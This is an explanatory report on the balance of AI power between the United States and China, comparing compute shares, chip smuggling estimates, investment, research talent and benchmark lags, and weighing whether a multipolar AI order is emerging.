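# AI power between the United States and China, and the case for a multipolar order

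## What it means for AI power to have one, two or many poles

AI power is a state's ability to build the most capable AI systems, run them at scale and decide who else may use them. In 2026 the United States and China hold most of it. American companies make the strongest models and design most of the chips that models run on. China comes second, and every other country is far behind. Analysts disagree about whether this will last, how it would affect other countries, and whether a world with several AI powers would be safer.

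Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) state the concentrated view most bluntly in *The AI Divide*, an essay for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. They write that the United States and China will control AI's future because the two countries employ 70 percent of the world's top machine-learning researchers and command 90 percent of its computing power. Latecomers to earlier technological revolutions could adopt the new machines gradually and catch up, but Winter-Levy and Leicht think AI will be different because its advantages compound. Computing power lets a country's companies train better models, which bring in users and revenue, and the revenue pays for more computing power. They foresee "technological vassalage" for much of the rest of the world.

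By contrast, Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that if current trends continue, the AI industry may become multipolar and more fragmented, making it harder for one or two countries to dominate. Rising defence budgets are supporting new makers of dual-use AI (products with both civilian and military uses) in places such as Israel, South Korea and Ukraine. AI companies are moving closer to their own governments and armed forces, which makes foreign customers wary of them, and many governments now want domestic suppliers. Investors have also begun to doubt that the enormous sums going into the most advanced models will pay off, and a market correction could shift attention to cheaper models that more countries can build.

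The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In the Chatham House paper, Bego grants that the United States and China are firmly ahead in building the most advanced systems, but expects smaller countries to gain ground in applying AI and spreading it through their economies. Bego calls these conclusions speculative, looks only a short way ahead, and explicitly assumes fairly steady technical progress. The paper does not consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Its forecast therefore does not cover a case where the leaders' models improve so fast that a second-best model is hardly worth having.

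That case depends on the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium." A country can do well with a free model it can download when the premium is small, and it then matters little who owns the best one. But if the premium is large and progress is fast, the state that controls the best model can ration access to it.

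### What it takes to build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting these numbers. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Compute is the computing power used for training and inference. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

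Lawmakers who need a fixed threshold for frontier AI have based it on training compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a yardstick for AI compute, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, one H100 would need about 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 of them running without a break would need nearly four months.

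Those chips pass through several countries before they reach a data centre. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, follows the chain:

- **Design.** Companies such as Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the chips but do not manufacture them.
- **Fabrication.** Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes an estimated 92 percent of the most advanced chips, a figure that Späth takes from studies of 2021 and 2024. South Korean plants, mainly Samsung's, make most of the rest.
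- **Equipment and materials.** Chipmakers depend in turn on ASML, a Dutch company that supplies almost all of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. China refines about 90 percent of the rare earths that the electronics industry needs.
- **Data centres and models.** Operators pack the chips into data centres with cooling and a large power supply. Developers train their models there and then sell access to them.

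This chain has several chokepoints, steps that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace. Some give their holders more leverage than others. ASML's machines contain American parts, which Washington has used to press the Netherlands into refusing export licences for China. No one has comparable leverage over China's rare earths. Späth concludes that no state outside the leading pair can realistically secure independent access to every layer, however much it spends. That conclusion concerns sovereign AI in the strictest sense, control of the whole chain. The term can also mean the ability to develop, run or govern AI without another state's permission, and a country might manage some of these but not others.

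For most states, the obstacle to building frontier AI is cost. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at more than $700 billion for 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. The European Union's plan for up to seven very large AI data centres, or "gigafactories", comes to 30 billion euros if all the hoped-for private money arrives. The gap is about twentyfold, though the companies' spending also pays for serving customers. Countries would also have to keep spending, because models need continuous updates to stay competitive, as Winter-Levy and Leicht point out. AI products, by contrast, have spread widely across the Global South, even as research, compute and investment have concentrated in a handful of jurisdictions, according to ORF (2026), an Indian think tank.

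A country that cannot train a frontier model can still use one, usually by buying access from a developer that runs the model on machines elsewhere. Stores of oil and weapons can last for a while after the supplier stops shipping, but Winter-Levy and Leicht observe that AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled", because every query needs the provider's infrastructure.

The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. No foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy, though the user still needs chips. Open models have so far caught up with frontier models within months, and Späth considers this the main reason second-tier states can still obtain advanced AI. This may not continue, because frontier developers are trying to stop rivals from reproducing their models cheaply. The frontier premium will depend partly on whether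 they succeed.

### Poles, hegemons and middle powers

Scholars of international relations describe an order by counting its poles. A pole is a state, or a bloc acting as one, strong enough that other states must plan around its choices. A unipolar order has one pole, a bipolar order has two, and a multipolar order has three or more. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) cites the bipolar Cold War, the American-led unipolar order that followed it, and the multipolar order just before the First World War. A state could be the only pole for a decade without achieving hegemony, which is the lasting ability to set the rules that other states live by.

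Owning an important technology does not make a state a pole. Britain, France, China, India, South Africa and Israel all developed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, as Al Majalla recalls, and the order stayed bipolar. A capable national AI model might change the order just as little. The number of poles also depends on the field. Tiido, in *Rising powers in the wake of America's decline*, asks whether today's general order has two great powers or three, the doubtful one being Russia, which owes its standing mainly to its territory, armed forces and nuclear arsenal. Russia is not a pole in AI, where the frontier developers are overwhelmingly American and Chinese.

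In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the present AI world bipolar. But on Segal's figures for May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI-cluster performance and China had 15 percent. One could equally call this a unipolar world with a strong runner-up. The choice of label depends on how far China can constrain American decisions, which cannot be determined from its share of chips alone.

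Other countries of consequence are usually called middle powers. Schwab and colleagues note that there has never been an agreed definition among international-relations scholars, who variously look to military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and what a government calls itself. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly but still disagree about it. Leicht has used it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that defining the term by wealth leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers, as well as Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has a large enough market, or enough regional influence or regulatory activity, to affect how others deploy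 models. The economist Diane Coyle's definition, as reported by Al Majalla, is broader still, including every OECD and middle-income country except the United States and China.

The definition of a middle power affects what one can conclude about them. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but the estimated compute used for both developers' models is below California's threshold, so Schwab and colleagues still count both countries as middle powers. One sufficiently large training run would remove either country from the group. Under that definition, no middle power can ever host a frontier developer, because a country that acquires one stops being a middle power. The definition therefore rules out in advance that middle powers can reach the frontier. A more useful definition for studying that question is a state other than the United States and China with enough market, industry or diplomatic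 weight to affect how AI is built or used. This definition is vague about how much weight is enough, and it puts the Netherlands, which has ASML, in the same category as countries whose influence rests mostly on their laws.

### Three meanings of "multipolar"

Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Building AI and governing it are different things, and a country can gain a share in either without the other. "Multipolar AI" may mean that several states can build competitive systems, that several states have a say in the rules, or simply that many firms compete. The second meaning is closer to what scholars call multilateralism. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the political scientist John Ruggie's classic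 definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles that lay down proper conduct for a whole class of actions.

Military AI capability is spreading while common rules weaken. Ukraine alone has more than 200 companies involved in making AI-powered drones, according to Späth, and the European Union, Israel, South Korea and Britain have growing dual-use industries. Yet Bego reports in the Chatham House paper that fewer governments are signing the statements that come out of the AI summits and of REAIM, a diplomatic process on responsible military AI, and that the United States and China increasingly opt out. Bego thinks a multipolar AI market would weaken common rules further. Governments would hesitate to restrain an industry they believed their security depended on, and some countries might use the absence of safeguards as a selling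 point. "Buy local" policies could also force out foreign firms, reducing competition across borders.

Kazakhstan lacks frontier AI capability but has sought a say in the rules. In the summer of 2026 it became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China launched, hoping to influence regional and global AI standards, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Membership does not prove influence, but many countries have no representation at all. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, warns that 118 countries are absent from major discussions of AI governance, according to The Express Tribune's *Will AI tear down the wall or build another?* Governments that do write rules seldom bind the companies that build the models. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent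 of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and outside the European Union none legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Competition among firms can flourish inside a single state. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation, and all three are American. A foreign customer who dislikes one can switch to another, but switching gives no protection against the US government, which has authority over all three. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its most capable models and, according to Winter-Levy and his co-authors, barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its newest model. It later lifted both restrictions.

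Firms also complicate the count of poles. Segal regards the leading laboratories as geopolitical actors that understand their systems better than regulators do and could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over tax or content. If so, counting only states leaves out some powerful actors. Natorski, who followed the multilateral talks on AI up to mid-2025, finds that states still make the decisive choices there, however many companies take part. But those talks produce mostly non-binding commitments, so they offer little evidence about who decides what a laboratory trains next. The events of June 2026 are stronger evidence that states hold more power than firms, at least in the United States. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government relented.

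### The questions in dispute

Researchers can determine how concentrated AI capability is largely by counting chips, money and skilled people and by testing models against one another. But most counts measure inputs, and a test measures performance on one set of tasks at one date. Neither directly shows what a state can do to its rivals.

It is uncertain whether the concentration would last and whether it would become political domination. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make their problems worse. Brookings accepts dependence as unavoidable but thinks countries can still prevent subordination if they keep some capacity and bargaining power of their own. No count can decide between these views, because the outcome lies in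 the future. The evidence consists of arguments about how an AI lead grows or shrinks over time, precedents from earlier technologies, and the record of how Washington and Beijing have treated countries that rely on them. That record is the most concrete evidence, but it covers only a few years and involves weaker AI systems than those in the most alarming arguments.

Spreading AI power would reduce any one state's ability to exploit the dependence of others, but it could also put dangerous systems into more hands. Chatham House lists both effects. Nobody has yet observed a multipolar order at the AI frontier, so the evidence on whether more poles would lower the risks is indirect. It comes from mathematical models of races, simulation games, opinion surveys and the history of attempts to share control of nuclear technology. How far this evidence supports a multipolar order depends on which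 kind the researchers had in mind. For instance, a model of competing companies may show that an extra competitor makes a race more dangerous without showing what would happen if more governments had a say in the rules.

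## Counting chips, money and researchers by country

Compute is the easiest ingredient of AI power to count, because a few companies sell nearly all the chips. Even so, three recent counts put China's share of the world total at about 15, 10 and 5 percent. The American share is above 70 percent in each. The counts differ mainly in how they assign a chip to a country, since a chip can be installed in Malaysia, belong to a company in Singapore and be used by a customer in Beijing.

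### Where the chips are and who owns them

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) counted compute by location. They searched company announcements, lists of supercomputers and the web for large systems built from AI chips, and kept those with at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance at the time. This left 470 systems for comparing countries. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the dataset, gave the same shares for May 2025, and Segal cites the same figures.

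The sample covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A partial sample can still give the right shares if it misses the same proportion in every country. Pilz and colleagues tested this for China by comparing their total with an estimate from the market-research firm IDC, and found that they had captured 10 to 20 percent there too. Coverage varied much more by chip, with the sample including about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China and under 4 percent of the chips Google designs for itself. In their data, China's share climbs to about 40 percent at the start of 2022 and then falls, but they are unsure whether this happened or the data were too thin. The Federal Reserve (2026), which reused the cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because there is so little public information about the country's computing infrastructure.

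The countries' shares also depend on the unit of measurement. AI chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and the shares of 75 and 15 percent refer to 16-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues also give totals in H100-equivalents (one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100), using the shortest number format each chip supports, down to 8 bits. By that measure, the American systems total 850,000 units, the Chinese 110,000 and those of the European Union 50,000, so China has less than 11 percent of the sample. Neither unit is a good guide to how well a chip runs finished models (inference), which depends heavily on how fast it can move data in and out of memory. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has about one-seventh of an H100's raw computing power but performs comparably on some inference work.

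A newer count tracks AI chips through customs. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that researchers can trace shipments from Taiwan because almost all advanced AI chips go through there for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished unit. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises the results published in October 2026, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Chips often pass through other countries on the way, so the count has to work out where assembled servers finally go. Mexico, for example, supplies roughly a quarter of American imports of AI-related goods, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*.

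China received about 18 percent of the chips by number but only 10 percent of the computing power, so the average chip reaching China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the gap to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls. The American share has grown. An investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, puts it at 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

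Recent shipments matter a great deal because the market is growing fast. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the latest twelve months account for about 60 percent of all the computing power sold to date. The chips that existed in March 2025, which Pilz and colleagues describe, would have made up only a third of total computing power by June 2026.

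A third method assigns chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates total sales of the leading chips and divides them among buyers using financial disclosures, analysts' estimates and data on large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The total American share must be higher, because this figure excludes xAI, CoreWeave and other American owners.

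| Count | How it assigns chips | Date | United States | China | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Location of the system | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | Sample holds 10–20% of world capacity |
| Epoch AI, customs | Destination of the chip | 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Does not show who uses the chips |
| Epoch AI, ownership | Home country of the owner | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity |

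Chip ownership does not show who uses the chips either. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use to train and run their models, and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Chips and their users can also be in different countries. The Emirati company G42 is to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies, according to project notes in Epoch AI's cluster data. A count by location would assign the whole campus to the Emirates, though OpenAI is among the intended users. Whether the campus makes the Emirates more powerful depends on who can decide what runs there, which counts of chips by location or owner do not show.

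### Smuggled chips and rented computers

The ownership count understates China's position because Chinese companies also use illegally obtained chips and chips located in other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of it.

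The estimate combines two lines of evidence. One starts from the chips that leave legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion or disappearance of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two companies account for almost nine-tenths of this total. Some employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, face charges, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to hold far fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. The researchers discount the total for allegations that may be false, then scale it up for undetected smuggling. They assume that the authorities and journalists catch about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. This assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, causes most of the uncertainty.

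The second method uses evidence from the grey market inside China. The researchers multiply the number of vendors by the volume each one handles, relying on reporters who interviewed sellers and saw contracts. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first.

Epoch AI notes that its result is close to earlier ones, including a median of 452,000 from the newsletter ChinaTalk. This agreement should carry limited weight, because ChinaTalk started from a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the resale half of Epoch AI's model borrows from the same study. If CNAS misjudged the number of vendors or their volumes, the error would affect all three estimates. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only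 $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Juniewicz writes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. It also means that some smuggled servers appear in Chinese customs records, which may be one reason the customs count gives China a larger share than the ownership count does.

Counting smuggled chips would raise China's ownership share from 5 percent to roughly 8 percent using the median smuggling estimate, or about 13 percent using the top of the range. This assumes a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents, based on Google's 5 million being about a quarter of it.

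Chinese companies also train models on rented capacity in data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign capacity supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts it at nearly a quarter, with smuggled chips providing a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Added to the 8 percent above, these two estimates would give Chinese users between 11 and 14 percent of world compute. This range is rough because it mixes sources and dates, but it suggests that Chinese companies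 use at least twice as much compute as the ownership count shows.

China could lose much of that extra capacity. Washington has moved to limit what cloud companies may rent to Chinese customers, and a single arrest can close a smuggling route. Legal purchases are no more predictable. The US government approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but Mathur cautions in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that approval does not guarantee delivery. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed models.

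### The claim that two countries hold 90 percent

Winter-Levy and Leicht's figure of 90 percent for the combined American and Chinese share of the world's computing power appears often in this debate. The most likely source is Pilz and colleagues, who found in March 2025 that the United States had 75 percent and China 15 percent. These add up to 90, but a match between round numbers doesn't prove the connection.

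If the claim that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the world's computing power is based on the sample of 470 systems, it extrapolates from at most a fifth of world capacity. The customs count puts the two countries' share at 82 percent, which leaves 18 percent for everyone else rather than 10. The ownership count puts the combined share of Chinese companies and the five largest American owners at 76 percent. Other American companies would have to own about 14 percent of the world's compute to bring that total to 90, and the published categories are too broad to check whether they do.

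The combined 90 percent of compute held by the United States and China matters less than how it is divided between them. The United States has five times China's compute by the 2025 sample, seven times by the customs count, and at least thirteen times by ownership. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at about sixteen. None of these ratios describes two comparable powers, although the combined figure can give that impression.

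### The effective number of poles

A simple formula turns a list of shares into a count of how many large players there are. Square each share, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the result:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Political scientists use the effective number, N, to count the parties in a parliament. N would be 1 if one state held everything and 4 if four states held a quarter each. The formula squares each share, so even dozens of tiny holders hardly affect N.

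Using the customs shares, the American 72 percent contributes 0.5184 to the sum of squared shares, and China's 10 percent contributes 0.01. If the remaining 18 percent is spread among many countries, it adds almost nothing, and N is 1 / 0.5284, or about 1.9. None of the studies publishes this number, which is calculated here from their shares. If a single country held the whole remainder, N would be 1.8. With the American share of 78 percent from early 2026, and China still at about 10 percent, N would be 1.6.

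The result of 1.9 is close to 2 only because the American share is 72 percent. China has almost no effect on it, so the result does not confirm that the AI world has two poles. If China's 10 percent were scattered among small states, N would rise slightly, to 1.93. Two states with half the world's compute each would score 2.0, nearly the same figure for a very different distribution of power.

The formula also assumes that independent states control the remaining 18 percent, but American companies own some of those chips and Chinese companies rent others. More fundamentally, whether a state counts as a pole may depend more on reaching a threshold of compute than on its share of the total. Chinese developers trail the American frontier by only about six months while using a small fraction of the hardware. If a tenth of the world's compute is enough to build a model that Washington has to worry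 about, China is a pole however low its share falls. But if influence comes from running AI across a whole economy, a country's total compute matters more. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, takes the second view. It expected Chinese models to draw level in 2025 and argued that America's real advantage was its much larger stock of chips.

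### Who can make more chips

In 2026, money has not been enough to secure compute. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can expand, because demand exceeded manufacturers' forecasts and new factories take years to build. A country's future share of compute therefore depends heavily on which factories will supply it.

China's main hope is Huawei, which in 2025 overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute within China, at least by its chips' rated performance. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia does worldwide in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

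In an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire explains that total computing output is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. Huawei has trouble with both. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, combined two older processors and had slightly lower specifications than an H100, with a probably larger gap in actual use. McGuire thinks Huawei is stuck at a manufacturing generation called 7 nanometres, while American designers move on to smaller transistors. The supply of memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. The Chinese company CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a fast type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of what it makes is usable. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable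 and poorly documented, so developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them.

McGuire favours strict export controls, and a widening gap would strengthen the case for them, but some evidence points the other way. China bought $49.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than a third of world sales and the most of any country for the sixth year running, according to industry figures in Exame's *IAs chinesas colam nas líderes* (2026). Exame rightly adds that these figures do not show how much of the equipment can make the most advanced processors. Huawei also announced a new design method in May 2026. If it works, Huawei's chips could by 2031 reach the transistor density that TSMC plans for 2028, according to a report by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited in Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*. Huawei would still be three years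 behind, but a forecast that ends in 2028 cannot include that gain.

The American lead depends on Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's components data, TSMC makes the advanced silicon wafers in the leading American-designed chips and does the main form of advanced packaging. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* points out that even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for packaging. China claims the island and could disrupt its exports. A blockade would leave existing American data centres running, but it would cut off the new chips that make up most of the stock each year. Chinese designers also illicitly had TSMC make millions of chips for them, McGuire says, so some of China's "domestic" hardware came from Taiwan too.

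China nevertheless appears more vulnerable to a general disruption in chip supply. Epoch AI estimates in an October 2026 study that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The study traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and models both a crisis over Taiwan and a break in trade. Because these tables cover the whole economy, including factories that put chips into phones and cars, the estimate is a better measure of general economic damage than of either country's ability to keep training frontier models.

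American chipmakers also depend on China. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials they buy originates there. That share is small, but a shortage of one material used in tiny amounts can stop a factory, and China dominates the supply of rare earths. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that American debates dwell on semiconductors, frontier models and cloud computing, where the United States is strongest. Also counting raw materials, energy, mobile networks and consumer devices, the report says, would show more areas where China could take the lead. This is a good reason not to treat compute shares as a measure of AI power in general, although a country still needs chips to train a model.

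### Money

The gap in private investment is even wider. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) quotes figures from Stanford University's AI Index 2026 that put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1.

This ratio exaggerates the difference in resources. Private investment usually means money that outside investors put into companies, and much of China's AI spending comes from elsewhere. The Chinese state finances AI through its own investment funds, including one of $8.2 billion for start-ups, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). That fund alone equals two-thirds of the Chinese private total for 2025, although it will presumably spend the money over several years. Large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also pay for data centres out of their own revenue. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that capital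 spending in 2026 will be about $764 billion for the five largest American cloud and internet companies and $102 billion for the main Chinese ones. That is a ratio of between 7 and 8 to 1, close to the customs ratio for chips.

RAND finds that Chinese policy has allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently, and that even massive state support has not overcome the chip shortage. Chinese developers cannot easily make up the difference from sales. Epoch AI estimates that the country's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no other business to fall back on, so they depend on new models to attract their next round of investment.

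### Researchers

China comes closest to the United States in AI talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number of them stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours. Hindustan Times reports that the Lowy Institute puts the United States ahead of China in every AI field except human resources. The newspaper also concluded, from a report by the research centre Carnegie China, that China is catching up fast in skilled workers.

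Winter-Levy and Leicht's figure, that the two countries employ 70 percent of the top machine-learning researchers, combines both countries and counts people by where they work, so it does not show each country's share or where the researchers trained. A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in California adds to American capability today. Her career is also evidence that Chinese universities can train such researchers, and China gains if she returns or if later graduates stay. Counts of talent also tend to identify "top" researchers by their papers at major conferences. Frontier developers publish only part of their work, so these counts can miss some of the people who matter most.

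Researchers need compute, and they can move more easily than data centres can. A Shanghai investor quoted in Hindustan Times said that talent may follow computing power, and that without chips China's best engineers might change jobs or leave the country. If that happened, the chip shortage would also reduce China's supply of researchers, the one input in which it has largely caught up.

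## Comparing the models: the United States, China and the rest

China has between a twentieth and a seventh of the world's AI compute, yet its best models usually match what American developers released four to eight months earlier. Several organisations measure this lag with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but they disagree about whether it is shrinking.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, American developers have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Among models released by the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. Qwen3-Max was slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and scored 146.8.

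Open-weight models have done better recently, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 ECI points. This lag is shorter partly because it covers a later period. It also covers a slightly different group of models, because American companies publish open models too and some Chinese developers keep their weights private.

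Two government bodies test the models themselves. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026 and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and cites a ranking by the private benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap had held steady. CAISI's next result was more favorable to China. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that open model, released in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model on hacking tasks and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

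Figures from autumn 2026 suggest that Chinese models were losing ground. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article cautions that Artificial Analysis had just changed its method and that the added tests, including one for invented facts, counted against Chinese models. Its figure of a nine-month lag is a projection. The closest measured figure is in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, but only in cyber capabilities.

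| Who measured | What they compared | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general capability | 2023 onwards | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general capability | January 2026 onwards | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months |
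| UK AISI | Cyber capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates differ less than one would expect from headlines about China closing the gap or falling behind. A single strong release can change the lag by several months, so a trend over two or three releases is weak evidence.

The most quoted figure is much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index of April 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The state newspaper's article China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent. Stanford's 2.7 percent comes from a ranking of user preferences, in which people see two anonymous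 answers and choose the better one. On a rating scale of this kind, a lead of *d* points means that users prefer the leader with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If the top model's rating is about 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is roughly 40 points, and users would choose the American answer 56 percent of the time. This suggests that the models are close in ordinary conversation. But the percentage itself means little, because the rating scale has no natural zero and everyday questions seldom require the hardest things a model can do.

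Developers outside the two countries are harder to rank. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3, which scored 134.9 on the ECI. The best American model of the time was 12 points ahead, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 was 4 or 5 points ahead. Mistral's model was about level with an Anthropic model of October 2024, so France trailed by only seven months. The gap in points was large because American models had improved sharply in that time. That comparison is old, but in November 2026 Tom's Hardware named only American developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, between the top model and the best Chinese one. A count by country also hides some foreign work. Google DeepMind's parent company is American, but Epoch AI lists it under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

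### How fewer chips can produce similar scores

If the United States has seven times China's compute and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, China is about two years behind in hardware. That is several times as long as its lag in models. One reason for the difference is that no country puts all its chips into one model. American companies divide theirs among several competing developers and hundreds of millions of users, while a Chinese developer needs only enough chips for its own training run.

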